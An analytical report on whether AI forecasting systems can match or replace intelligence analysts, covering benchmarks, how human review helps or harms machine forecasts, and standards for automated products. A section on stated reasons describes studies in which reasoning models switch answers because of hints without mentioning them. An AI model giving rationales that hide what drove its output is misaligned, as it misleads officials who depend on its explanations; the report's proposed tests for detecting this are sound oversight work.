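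In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, announced that AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a post on the blog Telling the Future, explains that "parity" here means statistically indistinguishable. This is weaker than showing that the two are equal, because there may be too few questions to detect a small difference. The post's author works with Preseen and so has a stake in the technology, but a year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

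On 5 September, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a contest on a public forecasting site, for the first time. Hindustan Times reports that other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, while people came third and fourth. An AI system had also placed high in the spring, when Preseen's system came third.

These results arrived sooner than Metaculus expected. When Metaculus (2026) launched its FutureEval benchmark in February, it said that its professional forecasters were still ahead and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. That projection may still prove accurate for the ordinary models on FutureEval's main leaderboard, which work from a standard prompt. The cup's leading AI entrants were specialised systems, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that ordinary models are about six months behind them.

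The cup is weaker evidence than its headline result suggests. Telling the Future compares such contests to exhibition matches. People enter voluntarily. This time they shared a prize of only $5,000 and may have spent just a few minutes on a question that a machine researched at length. When many systems compete over one season, luck also helps decide which one wins. However, the best human entrants already use AI for research, so the machines beat people who had AI help.

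Trading profits have attracted even more attention. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. That is hard to attribute to luck alone, but people also hear about such results because they are extreme. Preseen did not finish in the cup's top five. A trader can profit from a few badly priced questions and ignore the rest, while an intelligence service has to answer the questions its customers ask.

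All of these standings combine results from different subjects. FutureEval covers science, technology and health as well as geopolitics, and one of the cup's questions was about restrictions on data centres. No public test of current systems seems to cover only geopolitical questions, so the evidence that these systems match the best people at forecasting wars and coups is indirect.

### Leaked answers and easy questions

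Developers often test a system on past events because they can run thousands of questions in a day instead of waiting months for outcomes. They give the system only the information that existed at the time, then change its instructions and test it again. Human forecasters cannot practise on recent events in this way because they already know what happened.

Backtests of this kind can badly exaggerate accuracy. If the model's training data extend past the event, they may include reports that the ceasefire collapsed. Even if they do not, a search can return an article published before the deadline that an editor later updated with the outcome. The choice of question can also reveal the answer. Someone who writes questions in June about events in March is more likely to ask whether an obscure minister would resign if that minister did resign. Repeated tuning on the same past questions can also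 inflate measured accuracy, because some changes that improve accuracy on those questions will not help on new ones.

Collecting forecasts before anyone knows the outcome prevents leakage. ForecastBench and FutureEval both do this, so leakage cannot explain their results. An agency should give much less weight to a vendor's backtest than to either benchmark.

Live questions can still be easy, or unlike the ones intelligence analysts face. ForecastBench generates many of its questions automatically from data series, such as share prices. This produces many questions with clear answers, but skill at estimating whether a price will be higher next month may not carry over to forecasting ceasefires. The number of questions can also mislead, because 200 questions that all depend on whether one war spreads provide far less evidence than 200 unrelated ones.

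### Forecasts borrowed from people

A system that can search the web can often find the current forecast of a prediction market or a crowd of forecasters. If the market gives a ceasefire a 70 percent chance and the system copies that figure, it will score as well as the market without adding anything to the judgement of the people who trade there.

Combining forecasts makes the difference visible. For a simple average of two forecasts on a yes-or-no question,

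Brier score of the average = average of the two Brier scores − (gap between the forecasts)² ÷ 4

Suppose that the market's average score is 0.10 and a machine's is 0.12. If the machine's forecasts are usually within a few points of the market's, the average of the two forecasts will score about 0.11, worse than the market alone. If they typically differ by 25 percentage points, averaging lowers that score by about 0.016, to 0.094, which is better than either. Averaging in a weaker forecaster therefore helps only when its forecasts differ enough from the stronger one's.

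Bridgewater's system passed a test of this kind. It was less accurate than the market, but the two combined were more accurate than the market alone. Alur and colleagues could therefore say that the system added information, which a high score by itself would not have shown.

Independence matters beyond accuracy because an official who hears 70 percent from both an analyst and a machine may think each confirms the other. If both took the number from the same market, their agreement adds no evidence. Public markets also don't cover secret questions, so a system can't borrow forecasts from them where agencies need forecasts most. An agency could measure how much a system depends on people by scoring it with and without access to markets and published forecasts.

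Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that AI is flooding the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket, and quotes a founder of Preseen who expects AI systems to dominate them soon. A machine that copies a market price may then be copying other machines, which would make the price a poor stand-in for human judgement when comparing people with machines.

### Rare events, distant events and "what if"

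The Brier score penalizes a missed disaster and a false alarm equally, but Tetlock and Mellers note that people do not judge them equally. They write that forecasters who were wrong only once should not expect acclaim if the event they missed was World War III.

Suppose two forecasters each answer 100 questions about whether a war will start, and only one war does. The first gives every war a 1 percent chance. The second gives 30 percent to the war that happens and 10 percent to each of the other 99. The first has an average Brier score of 0.010 and the second 0.015. Lower is better, so the forecaster who gave no warning scores better, though many officials would rather have had the second.

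Calibration also takes longer to check when events are rare. If wars of a certain kind start in 3 percent of cases, a set of 100 questions will include one war or none about a fifth of the time. A system that always forecast 1 percent could easily look well calibrated for years. The same is true of analysts, so current rankings are weak evidence of how accurate analysts or machines would be on the forecasts an intelligence service would most regret getting wrong.

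Near misses cause a related problem. Tetlock and Mellers imagine a question about whether Chinese and Japanese forces will have a fatal clash by a certain date. If the date passes without one, anyone who gave a high probability gets a bad score, even though one reckless junior officer could have caused a clash.

Most scored questions also close within months, whereas nobody can score the forecast about colds until 2040. People forecast the near future much better than the distant one. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters looking 300 days ahead distinguished events that would happen from those that wouldn't about as well as ordinary forecasters did looking 60 days ahead. It is unknown whether machines' accuracy falls at the same rate.

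Officials often want a conditional forecast, such as how much an offer of security guarantees would improve a ceasefire's chances. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year ago and found they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts there thought the systems had probably improved since then but still trailed the best superforecasters. Conditional forecasts are hard to score whether a person or a machine makes them, because if nobody offers the guarantees, the forecast can't be checked.

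### The comparison that is missing

Two results together give only weak support for the claim that machines are now better than analysts. In 2014 a crowd without clearances beat a market of analysts who had them, and in 2026 machines match the best members of such crowds. But the crowd won through its aggregation rule, against a market that few people used, on questions suited to the public. The machines matched superforecasters 12 years later on different questions, and neither comparison included finished intelligence.

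No published study appears to have directly compared current automated systems with cleared analysts on the same questions and evidence. Agencies may have done so in secret, and Hürriyet Daily News reports that Mantic has worked for the British government but does not specify the work.

Mandel's proposal for a fair test of the classified market could be extended to machines. He wanted agencies to give one set of questions both to the market and to analysts working in their usual way, with some of the analysts using likelihood words and others using numbers. An agency could add an automated system and run both the analysts and the system twice, once with public sources only and once with classified reports as well:

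| | Public sources only | Public and classified sources |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Analysts | How well they do without secrets | How well they do now |
| Automated system | Close to today's public benchmarks | No public evidence |

Different analysts would have to fill the two cells in the top row, because nobody can disregard a secret she has already read. Comparing the columns would show how much the secrets help each kind of forecaster, and comparing the rows would show which kind makes better use of the same evidence. The agency would also need a good rule for combining the analysts' forecasts. Otherwise it might repeat the mistake people made with the 30 percent claim, and credit the machine with an advantage that came from how the forecasts were combined.

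## When human review improves a machine forecast and when it makes it worse

A person can improve a machine's forecast even if she is less accurate than the machine. She can also make it worse if she has too much influence on the result or changes the wrong forecasts. Which happens depends partly on arithmetic and partly on how people respond to a machine's advice.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which intelligence analysts review forecasts from a current AI system. The evidence comes from students, online workers and military cadets. Some made forecasts, and others did tasks such as recognising aircraft.

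### How much weight a less accurate forecaster should get

The simplest case is the contributor, whose forecast a fixed rule averages with the machine's. Let *M* be the square root of the machine's Brier score and *H* the square root of the human's. These are their root-mean-square errors, which measure how far each one's forecasts typically are from the outcome. Then let

*r* = average of (machine's error × human's error) ÷ (*M* × *H*)

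where an error is the forecast minus the outcome. If the two do badly on the same questions, *r* is close to 1, and if they do badly on different questions, it is lower. On yes-or-no questions it cannot fall below 0, because when an event happens neither forecast can be too high, and when it doesn't happen neither can be too low.

If the human gets weight *w* and the machine gets the rest, the Brier score of the average is

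(1 − *w*)² × *M*² + 2*w*(1 − *w*) × *r* × *M* × *H* + *w*² × *H*²

Giving the human a little weight reduces the first term by about 2*w* × *M*² and adds about 2*w* × *r* × *M* × *H* through the second. The third term is negligible when *w* is small. The human therefore helps only if

*r* < *M* ÷ *H*

Suppose the machine's Brier score is 0.09 and the analyst's is 0.16, so that *M* is 0.3 and *H* is 0.4. The analyst can help if *r* is below 0.75. If *r* is 0.6, the results are:

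| Weight on the analyst | Brier score of the average |
| --- | --- |
| 0 (machine alone) | 0.090 |
| 0.17 (the best weight) | 0.087 |
| 0.34 | 0.090 |
| 0.50 | 0.099 |
| 1 (analyst alone) | 0.160 |

The less accurate analyst improves the forecast only if her forecast gets about a third of the weight or less. At best, including it lowers the score by about 3 percent, whereas giving it half the weight raises the score by about 9 percent. If *r* were 0.8, giving her forecast any weight would make the combined forecast worse.

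An agency can check the same condition without calculating *r*. The analyst helps if the average squared gap between her forecasts and the machine's is larger than the difference between their Brier scores. Here that difference is 0.07, so their forecasts would typically have to differ by more than about 26 percentage points for her to help.

The best weight will vary by subject. The analyst's judgment may deserve most of the weight on a government whose secret communications she reads and none on the price of oil. An agency would need a separate record for each kind of question, and a weight estimated from a few dozen outcomes could easily be wrong.

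### Choosing which forecasts to change

A reviewer does not apply a fixed weight. She approves most forecasts and changes some, so the result depends on which ones she picks.

Suppose a machine gives the right answer to 75 of 100 yes-or-no questions. The reviewer reverses 10 of its 25 wrong answers and 15 of its 75 right ones. She has caught 40 percent of the errors and spoiled only 20 percent of the correct answers, but accuracy has fallen from 75 percent to 70. For her review to help,

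share of wrong answers reversed ÷ share of right answers reversed > machine's accuracy ÷ (1 − machine's accuracy)

If a machine is right 75 percent of the time, a reviewer improves its accuracy only if she is more than three times as likely to reverse a wrong answer as a right one. If the machine is right 90 percent of the time, she has to be more than nine times as likely. A reviewer who used to improve accuracy can therefore start to reduce it when the agency buys a better machine, even if she is as good at her job as before.

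Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe an experiment that shows both outcomes. The researchers used the same interface and the same pool of participants for several tasks, and an AI with the same accuracy:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with the AI's advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
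| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

People who were barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews made the AI's answers worse. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, though they did not test this directly, that these people did not know when to ignore the AI, while people who could recognise birds did.

### What the average experiment found

The fake-review result is more typical. Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured each effect in standard deviations of performance (Hedges' *g*) so that they could compare tasks scored in different ways. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

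Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using an almost entirely different set of studies, which AI agents found, read and coded.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kind of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

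People did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the stronger of the two alone. A vendor who reports only the first comparison can truthfully say that analysts improve with the product, even if the product would do better without them.

The average in the 2024 analysis combines gains and losses. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, with an effect of +0.46, but when the AI was better, adding people reduced performance, with an effect of -0.54. In more than 95 percent of the systems, the human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so these results apply mainly to reviewers and provide little evidence about contributors whose forecasts are combined using fixed weights.

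If AI systems now match the best human forecasters on public questions, as the latest tournaments suggest, most analysts who review AI forecasts on those questions probably make them worse. Analysts may still improve forecasts on questions that depend on reports the AI system was not given.

The exact numbers warrant caution because few of the experiments involved forecasting and their results varied enormously. The comparison with "the better of the two" is also slightly unfair to the combination, because in a small experiment the better performer often owes part of its score to luck. In the 2026 analysis, that comparison rests on only 171 of 1,955 results. Vaccaro and colleagues checked the AI agents' work on only 30 papers at each step.

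The 2024 analysis found that showing people the AI's reasons made no significant difference, but in the 2026 analysis, people improved more over working alone when the AI's reasons were shown. Generative AI may give better explanations, but the newer finding is exploratory and the studies differed in other ways. The 2026 analysis also found better results when people and AI did different parts of a task than when both made the whole decision. In forecasting, the analyst might judge whether two reports share a source and let the machine estimate the probability.

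*Hybrid Intelligence Forecasting* (2025), a review of the forecasting literature, finds that combining human and machine forecasts often improves accuracy. It also claims that AI does worse than people when a problem is complex or data are sparse, though newer systems have at least weakened that claim. The problems it considers unsolved include how to get people to trust a machine the right amount and how to deal with forecasts that are too alike.

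### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias makes a reviewer accept the machine's mistakes. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied this bias in 9,000 adults from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The study randomized whether the advice was correct.

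People who knew the least about AI changed their answers about 20 percent of the time after receiving advice from an AI. The rate was 25 percent among people with a modest background in AI and 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do. If so, a short introductory course on AI could make analysts more credulous about its advice.

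Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point and 702 members of the public of similar age and education. After adjusting for differences such as performance in practice rounds, they estimated that cadets switched to the AI's answer 8 percent of the time when it was wrong, compared with 18 percent for the public. Cadets also changed their answer more often when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively (8.5 percent) than when it was still in testing (4.6 percent), while the public hardly distinguished between the two.

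The difference is encouraging for agencies that train their reviewers, but the researchers could not show that training caused it. The cadets took part three years after the public did and may differ in other ways.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, and conclude that needless distrust was much more common than automation bias. The 45 percent figure is probably too high, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the advice matched the person's first answer. People who agreed with correct advice from the start did not switch, so they would be counted as having rejected it. The analysis covers 1,592 rounds, which is close to the total expected to have AI advice: 702 people with five easy rounds each, and advice in four of nine conditions, gives about 1,560.

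Recognizing aircraft under time pressure is very different from forecasting a ceasefire, where an analyst may have a day to think and nobody can check the answer for months. The experiments also left out one kind of automation bias, in which people overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it. This may be the greater danger with a nightly list of 400 forecasts, because a reviewer will naturally look at the forecasts that changed and skip one that stayed at 3 percent when it should have risen to 30.

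More accurate machines may make this worse. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review in which people made more such errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A reviewer who has found nothing wrong in 200 forecasts will probably read the next one less carefully.

### Rejecting good advice after a visible mistake

People can also abandon a machine that forecasts better than they do. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments. In the first, 361 participants played admissions officers and predicted how well real business-school students had done. Beforehand, some watched a statistical model make 15 predictions and saw how each turned out, some made 15 predictions themselves, some did both, and some did neither. All then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine a cash bonus.

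The model was more accurate than the people in every experiment. Yet participants who had seen its forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it beat them. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a human who made the same mistake.

Even a perfectly calibrated machine will often look wrong. If it gives each of many ceasefires a 70 percent chance of holding, about 30 percent of them will collapse. An official who remembers those collapses may conclude that the machine has failed, although its probabilities were right. A reviewer who reacts the same way will start overriding good forecasts after the first bad week.

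Other experiments found the opposite. In six studies reported in *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), ordinary people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The two findings are compatible if people begin by trusting algorithms and lose that trust when they see errors, which is roughly what Dietvorst and colleagues proposed.

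Logg and colleagues measured how far people moved towards advice. If an analyst starts at 0.8, sees the machine's 0.6 and settles on 0.75, she has moved a quarter of the way and given her own forecast three-quarters of the weight. People tended to give all advice too little weight, even when they preferred the algorithm's. In the earlier example, where the best weight on the analyst's forecast was 0.17, a reviewer who moved only a quarter of the way towards the machine's forecast would worsen the Brier score from 0.090 to about 0.12.

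*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) found that people will use an algorithm's forecasts if they can modify them even slightly. An agency could let a reviewer move a forecast by up to, say, five percentage points and require a second opinion for anything larger. That would limit the damage from bad overrides but also delay the rare large correction that an agency most wants from a human.

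Military crews have made deadly mistakes both by rejecting correct machine judgments and by accepting wrong ones. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after its crew, according to Kahn and colleagues, rejected the combat system's correct identification of the plane as civilian. In 2003 errors in the Patriot missile's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn partly blame an established practice of deferring to the automated settings. Telling crews to trust machines less would therefore have been good advice for the Patriot crews but bad advice for the crew of the *Vincennes*.

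### Seeing the machine's number first

A reviewer usually starts from the machine's forecast, which makes her own less useful. If the analyst with a Brier score of 0.16 sees the machine's number first and moves halfway towards it on every question, her score improves to 0.099. That is still worse than the machine's 0.090, so replacing the machine's number with hers would make the forecast less accurate. If the agency knew that she always moved exactly halfway, it could work out her original view and give it the right weight. In practice people move by different amounts on different questions, so the agency can't recover that view.

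Seeing public information can also make a crowd less accurate. *Operational Collective Intelligence of Humans and Machines* (Gurney, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which people estimated companies' earnings. Those who could see public information gave too little weight to what they knew privately. Their individual estimates became more accurate, but the crowd's average became less so. In an intelligence agency, the private information might be a report that the machine could not read.

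The best-known experiment with language models did not find this effect consistently. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024), 991 people answered six forecasting questions. Two groups could each consult an assistant built on a leading model of the time. The researchers instructed one assistant to follow the practices of superforecasters, and the other to be overconfident and ignore how often similar events happen. A control group had a weaker model that gave no predictions.

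People who used a good assistant and people who used one designed to give bad advice were both 24 to 28 percent more accurate than the control group. Surprisingly, the bad assistant helped almost as much as the good one. People may have benefited from discussing the question and ignored the assistant's number, or the instructions may not have made the advice very bad. One unusual question also strongly affected the results. Without it, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41 percent and the bad one by 29 percent.

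Six questions are too few to settle whether assistants make a crowd's forecasts too similar. The study also compared people with a strong assistant to people with a weak one. This comparison shows that AI can help a forecaster, but not that the forecaster improved on what the assistant would have forecast alone.

### A second person only when the first disagrees with the machine

One way to keep the two judgements separate is to collect both before anyone compares them. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, tested a simple procedure for yes-or-no answers:

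1. One person and the machine answer independently.
2. If they agree, their answer is final.
3. If they disagree, a second person decides.

The procedure ensures that at least one person has reached every final forecast herself, without asking her to approve a number she has already seen.

Suppose each person is right 70 percent of the time, the machine is right 75 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. The final answer is correct in three situations:

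| Situation | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| First person and machine both right | 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.525 |
| First person right, machine wrong, second person right | 0.70 × 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.1225 |
| First person wrong, machine right, second person right | 0.30 × 0.75 × 0.70 = 0.1575 |
| Total | 0.805 |

The tree needs an average of 1.4 human judgements per question, because the first person and the machine disagree 40 percent of the time and each disagreement requires a second human judgement. A majority vote among three people, with the third voting only if the first two disagree, would be right 78.4 percent of the time and need an average of 2.42 judgements. For a nightly list of 400 forecasts, the tree would take about 560 human judgements and the vote about 970. Both are far more than an agency would need if its analysts opened only a few forecasts a day.

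Berger and colleagues applied the tree to six existing datasets, two of them about geopolitical forecasting. The first had forecasts from 111 online workers and the USC team's best statistical model on 52 questions from IARPA's Hybrid Forecasting Competition. The second had forecasts from 500 members of the public and the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 422 questions from ForecastBench. The tree was more accurate than a three-person majority vote by about 10.4 percentage points on the competition questions and 4.5 on the ForecastBench questions. It also needed 28 percent fewer human judgements on the competition questions.

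The tree was more accurate than groups of people, but in all six datasets it was less accurate than the machine alone.

The reason is that the tree overturns the machine's answer only when two people disagree with it. If two people who are each right 70 percent of the time independently reach the same answer, that answer is right about 84 percent of the time, so they should overrule a machine that is right 75 percent of the time. If the second person always makes the same mistakes as the first, their agreement is no better evidence than one person's opinion, and the tree's accuracy falls to 70 percent.

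Real people were much closer to the second case. In the competition data, they agreed with one another far more than with the machine, even after allowing for chance. The 2002 Iraq estimate exposed the same weakness, since many of its reviewers shared one assumption. An agency that used the tree would do well to pick a second analyst with a different background, or at least one who had not read the first analyst's reasoning.

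These results also come from old machines and people who were not professional analysts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from June 2024, and Berger and colleagues used a version that had market prices for some questions, so its answers were not fully independent of human judgement. Better analysts would improve the tree's results, but a better machine would make it harder for two people to justify overturning its answer.

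The tree also discards information an official needs, because it treats 51 percent and 99 percent as the same answer. An agency could adapt it by calling in a second analyst whenever the first analyst's forecast differs from the machine's by more than, say, 20 percentage points, and then combining all three probabilities. Nobody seems to have tested that version.

An agency can choose the probability at which the machine's forecast counts as a "yes". If it sets the threshold for a possible invasion at 10 percent, the forecast will often count as a "yes", and only one analyst has to agree for the agency to issue a warning. At 90 percent, a warning will usually need the support of two analysts. The agency can use the threshold to decide how many false alarms it will accept to avoid missing a war.

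### Recording and scoring overrides

The evidence supports asking the analyst for her own probability before she sees the machine's. The agency should then record her first number, the machine's number and the one it publishes. With all three it can find out whether her review helped, as in this invented example:

| Event | Analyst's first forecast | Machine | Published | Happened? | Change in Brier score from review |
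| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ceasefire holds | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.75 | Yes | −0.10 |
| Road to the camps closes | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | No | −0.16 |
| Minister resigns | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.40 | No | +0.15 |
| Port reopens | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.90 | Yes | 0 |

The last column is the published forecast's score minus the machine's, so a negative number means the analyst improved the forecast. She improved the first two forecasts and made the third worse by giving too little weight to the machine, which was right. On the fourth question she accepted the machine's number, which turned out better than her own.

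In this example, the analyst's first forecasts have an average score of 0.133, the machine's 0.108 and the published ones 0.081, where lower is more accurate. The analyst was less accurate than the machine but still improved the result. An agency that recorded only the published forecasts could not have known that she had improved them.

Four questions are too few to show whether an analyst's overrides improve the forecasts. Suppose an analyst repeatedly raises the machine's forecast from 0.6 to 0.8, and such events do happen 80 percent of the time. Her overrides improve the Brier score by 0.04 on average, but each one improves it by 0.12 if the event happens and worsens it by 0.28 if it doesn't. She would need about 64 independent overrides before her average gain was likely to be twice its standard error. At one a week, that would take more than a year, so agencies will usually have to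 pool the overrides of several analysts who cover similar subjects.

Agencies should score the machine forecasts an analyst approves as well as the ones she overrides. If her record includes only the forecasts she changed, the safest way to protect it is to change nothing. Scoring approvals also shows how often she gave up a better forecast of her own to accept the machine's, which is the closest agencies can get to measuring automation bias in practice.

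Making an independent forecast on all 400 questions every night would take too much of the analysts' time. The agency could instead ask for one on 20 questions chosen at random, including some on which the machine reported no change. Over a few months it would collect enough data to estimate *r* for the main subjects and to see where the analysts' forecasts deserve some weight. It should also show reviewers the machine's long-run record on each subject beside its forecast, so that they do not have to judge it by the last mistake they remember.

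## What a fully automated forecast would need before an agency could use it

Suppose an automated system forecasts a 72% chance that country X will close the strait by 1 March, and no analyst has seen the forecast. The public US rules probably allow an agency to send it to officials, as long as someone is accountable for the system and the product meets the standards in Directive 203. A number alone fails most of those standards. The system would also have to supply the sources, reasoning and alternatives that an analyst normally adds, and the agency would need a way to check them.

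*Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) was an early attempt at this kind of test. McMahon, a US intelligence analyst on a fellowship at Harvard's Belfer Center, worked out what a generative AI tool would have to do to meet two of the nine tradecraft standards: separating evidence from assumptions and judgements, and analysing alternatives. He chose those two because they seemed easiest to test with a simple tool and some sample data, but he reported no test results. He also assumed that an analyst would use the tool and could fill the gaps it left.

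The forecast needs a clear definition of "closure" before anyone tests the rest of it. Country X could announce a closure that it can't enforce, or lay a few mines that scare insurers into stopping the traffic, and it would be unclear whether either counted. The agency might define closure as commercial transits staying below a fifth of their usual level for seven days. Software can then add the word "likely", which the directive's scale requires for a probability of 72 percent.

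### Sources, assumptions and alternatives

A system's rationale might cite satellite images of crews loading mines, a naval officer's remark that orders have arrived, and a dozen press articles about threats to shipping. McMahon wanted such a tool to mark exact quotations, report facts without characterising them, and cite its documents so that an analyst could recreate the finding. In his example, a surveillance team watches a driver run red lights and go the wrong way down a one-way street. The tool should list those actions and, if it calls the driving evasive, cite a source for what evasive driving looks like.

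Current systems can do most of this when told to. Software can confirm that each cited document exists and contains the quoted words. Paraphrases are harder to check because a person or another model has to judge whether they claim more than the source does, for example by turning "crews loaded mines" into "the navy is preparing to close the strait".

Source quality is harder still. ODNI lists access, motivation, validation, age and possible deception among the factors that a product can describe. A system can copy these from a report that records them, but it can't copy a doubt about the naval officer that a case officer never wrote down. An agency could test the system on old files where one source is known to have lied or two reports are known to have had the same origin, and check whether the forecast responds correctly. The test would show how well the system handles known kinds of source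 problems, but not whether the naval officer is telling the truth. The system should also list the collections it searched, so that readers can see whether it lacked access to the most sensitive reporting.

The rationale might separate its parts like this:

| Part | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Evidence | Images from 12 January show crews loading mines onto two ships |
| Assumption | X's leaders would accept losing their own oil exports |
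| Judgement | X is likely to close the strait by 1 March |

Directive 203 says that intelligence products should state any assumption their argument depends on and explain what follows if it is wrong. An automated system may explain the consequences better than an analyst because it can repeat the whole forecast under the opposite assumption. If reversing the assumption about oil exports lowers the probability from 72 to 25 percent, the official learns how much the forecast depends on it. But nobody can confirm that a list of assumptions is complete. For example, the system may leave out its assumption that the officer's remark was genuine.

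McMahon asked that the tool offer plausible alternatives and explain why each was less persuasive than the main judgement. A contributor to The Cipher Brief argues that AI can now test competing hypotheses at a scale that used to take too much labour. For example, the system could compare a planned closure with an exercise, a bluff during negotiations and a defence against invasion. Pfaff warns that generative models also produce many convincing but wrong hypotheses, so a longer list isn't necessarily better. The agency can at least check that the probabilities are consistent. If only one explanation can be true and the system gives 72 percent to a closure, 25 percent to a bluff and 10 percent to an exercise, the total of 107 percent shows a mistake. Once enough questions have resolved, the agency can also count how often the actual explanation was on the list.

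The standard on argumentation requires coherent reasoning that supports the judgement and acknowledges contrary information. Language models write clear arguments, and a reviewer can check the text for both requirements, but she can't tell from it whether that reasoning produced the number in the forecast.

### The stated reasons may not be the real ones

McMahon cites a principle from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that an explanation should accurately reflect how a system produced its output. Suppose the strait system found a prediction market that put the chance of a closure at 70 percent, settled on a forecast of 72 percent, and wrote three paragraphs about mines as its explanation. Every sentence could be true and well sourced, but the official would be wrong to think that the mines explained the forecast.

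*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested for this problem by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the paper checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39 percent. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that admitted it, so a detailed rationale can still omit what influenced the answer.

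METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reached a more optimistic result in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When hints were complicated enough that a model had to work through them to use them, its written reasoning nearly always showed that work. This is encouraging for tasks that need many steps, but a forecast doesn't necessarily need them, since a model can copy a figure of 70 percent from a market in one step. Both experiments used models that are now old, and neither involved intelligence forecasts.

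People misreport their reasons too. But an agency can do something with a machine that it can't do with an analyst, which is to remove one piece of evidence and have it make the same forecast again with no memory of the first attempt. The results might look like this:

| Evidence given to the system | Average of ten runs |
| --- | --- |
| Everything | 72% |
| Everything except the satellite images | 70% |
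| Everything except the officer's remark | 71% |
| Everything except the market price | 49% |

If single runs typically vary by 6 percentage points around their average, the difference between two averages of ten runs has a standard error of about 2.7 points. Chance could easily explain the small drops but not the drop of 23 points. A rationale that attributes the forecast to the images and omits the market would therefore be misleading.

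The test can miss a claim that matters if two reports contain it, because removing either one may not change the forecast. The agency therefore has to remove them together. The test also shows only what influenced the forecast, so an analyst may still have to judge whether it should have. This small version took 40 runs, and repeating it for 5,000 forecasts would take 200,000, so an agency would probably use it on a sample and on its most important forecasts.

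Good records make the test easier. The Cipher Brief's contributor wants the tradecraft standards to cover the data a system used, the prompts it received and the reasons for choosing that model. The searchable log also proposed there would show that the system opened the market's page, but not how much the price affected the answer.

### A probability does not convey confidence

Two forecasts of 72 percent can differ greatly in confidence, because confidence depends on the evidence and logic behind them.

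Suppose that for one of them the system has several independent sources on a government that hasn't made up its mind. No single new report is likely to move the forecast far. The other depends almost entirely on the naval officer. The system gives an 80 percent chance that his remark is genuine, in which case a closure is 85 percent likely, and otherwise it is 20 percent likely:

0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.72

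If the officer turns out to be a fraud, the second forecast drops to 20 percent. An official who knows this might ask for another check on him before sending ships, but if she sees only the forecast number, she has no reason to ask.

Scoring doesn't reveal the difference either, because if both probabilities are right, each forecast has the same expected Brier score, about 0.20. A perfectly calibrated system could still leave an agency's readers unaware of which forecasts depend on one man.

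Developers sometimes use the spread between repeated runs as a measure of confidence. Five runs given the same false report may agree closely, so a narrow spread shows that the system is stable but is little guide to the quality of the evidence. A better measure would be how far the forecast moves when the system treats its most important source as wrong. Here the forecast moves 52 points, so its confidence rating should be low. The agency could later check such ratings by testing whether forecasts with high ratings moved less than others when new reports arrived.

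Engineers often call a model's probability its "confidence score", which can cause mistakes because "confidence" means something else to intelligence readers. A dashboard that displays "72%, high confidence" also seems to break the rule in Directive 203 against putting a probability and a confidence level in the same sentence. The Cipher Brief's contributor says that very polished visuals can suggest more certainty than the intelligence supports, and wants digital products to display uncertainty and confidence as carefully as written ones do.

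In *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, recommended presenting such material in layers. The main product would stay readable for people without technical training, and readers could request more detail on the system's performance and limitations. For the strait, the top layer could read: "X is likely to close the strait by 1 March (72 percent). Our confidence is low because the judgement depends on one unconfirmed source." The lower layer would contain the source tests and the system's record.

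### Consistency and accuracy

If a forecast changes from yesterday's 64 percent, Directive 203 requires the product to explain whether new information or different reasoning caused the change, and warns against boilerplate. A daily product only has to note the change.

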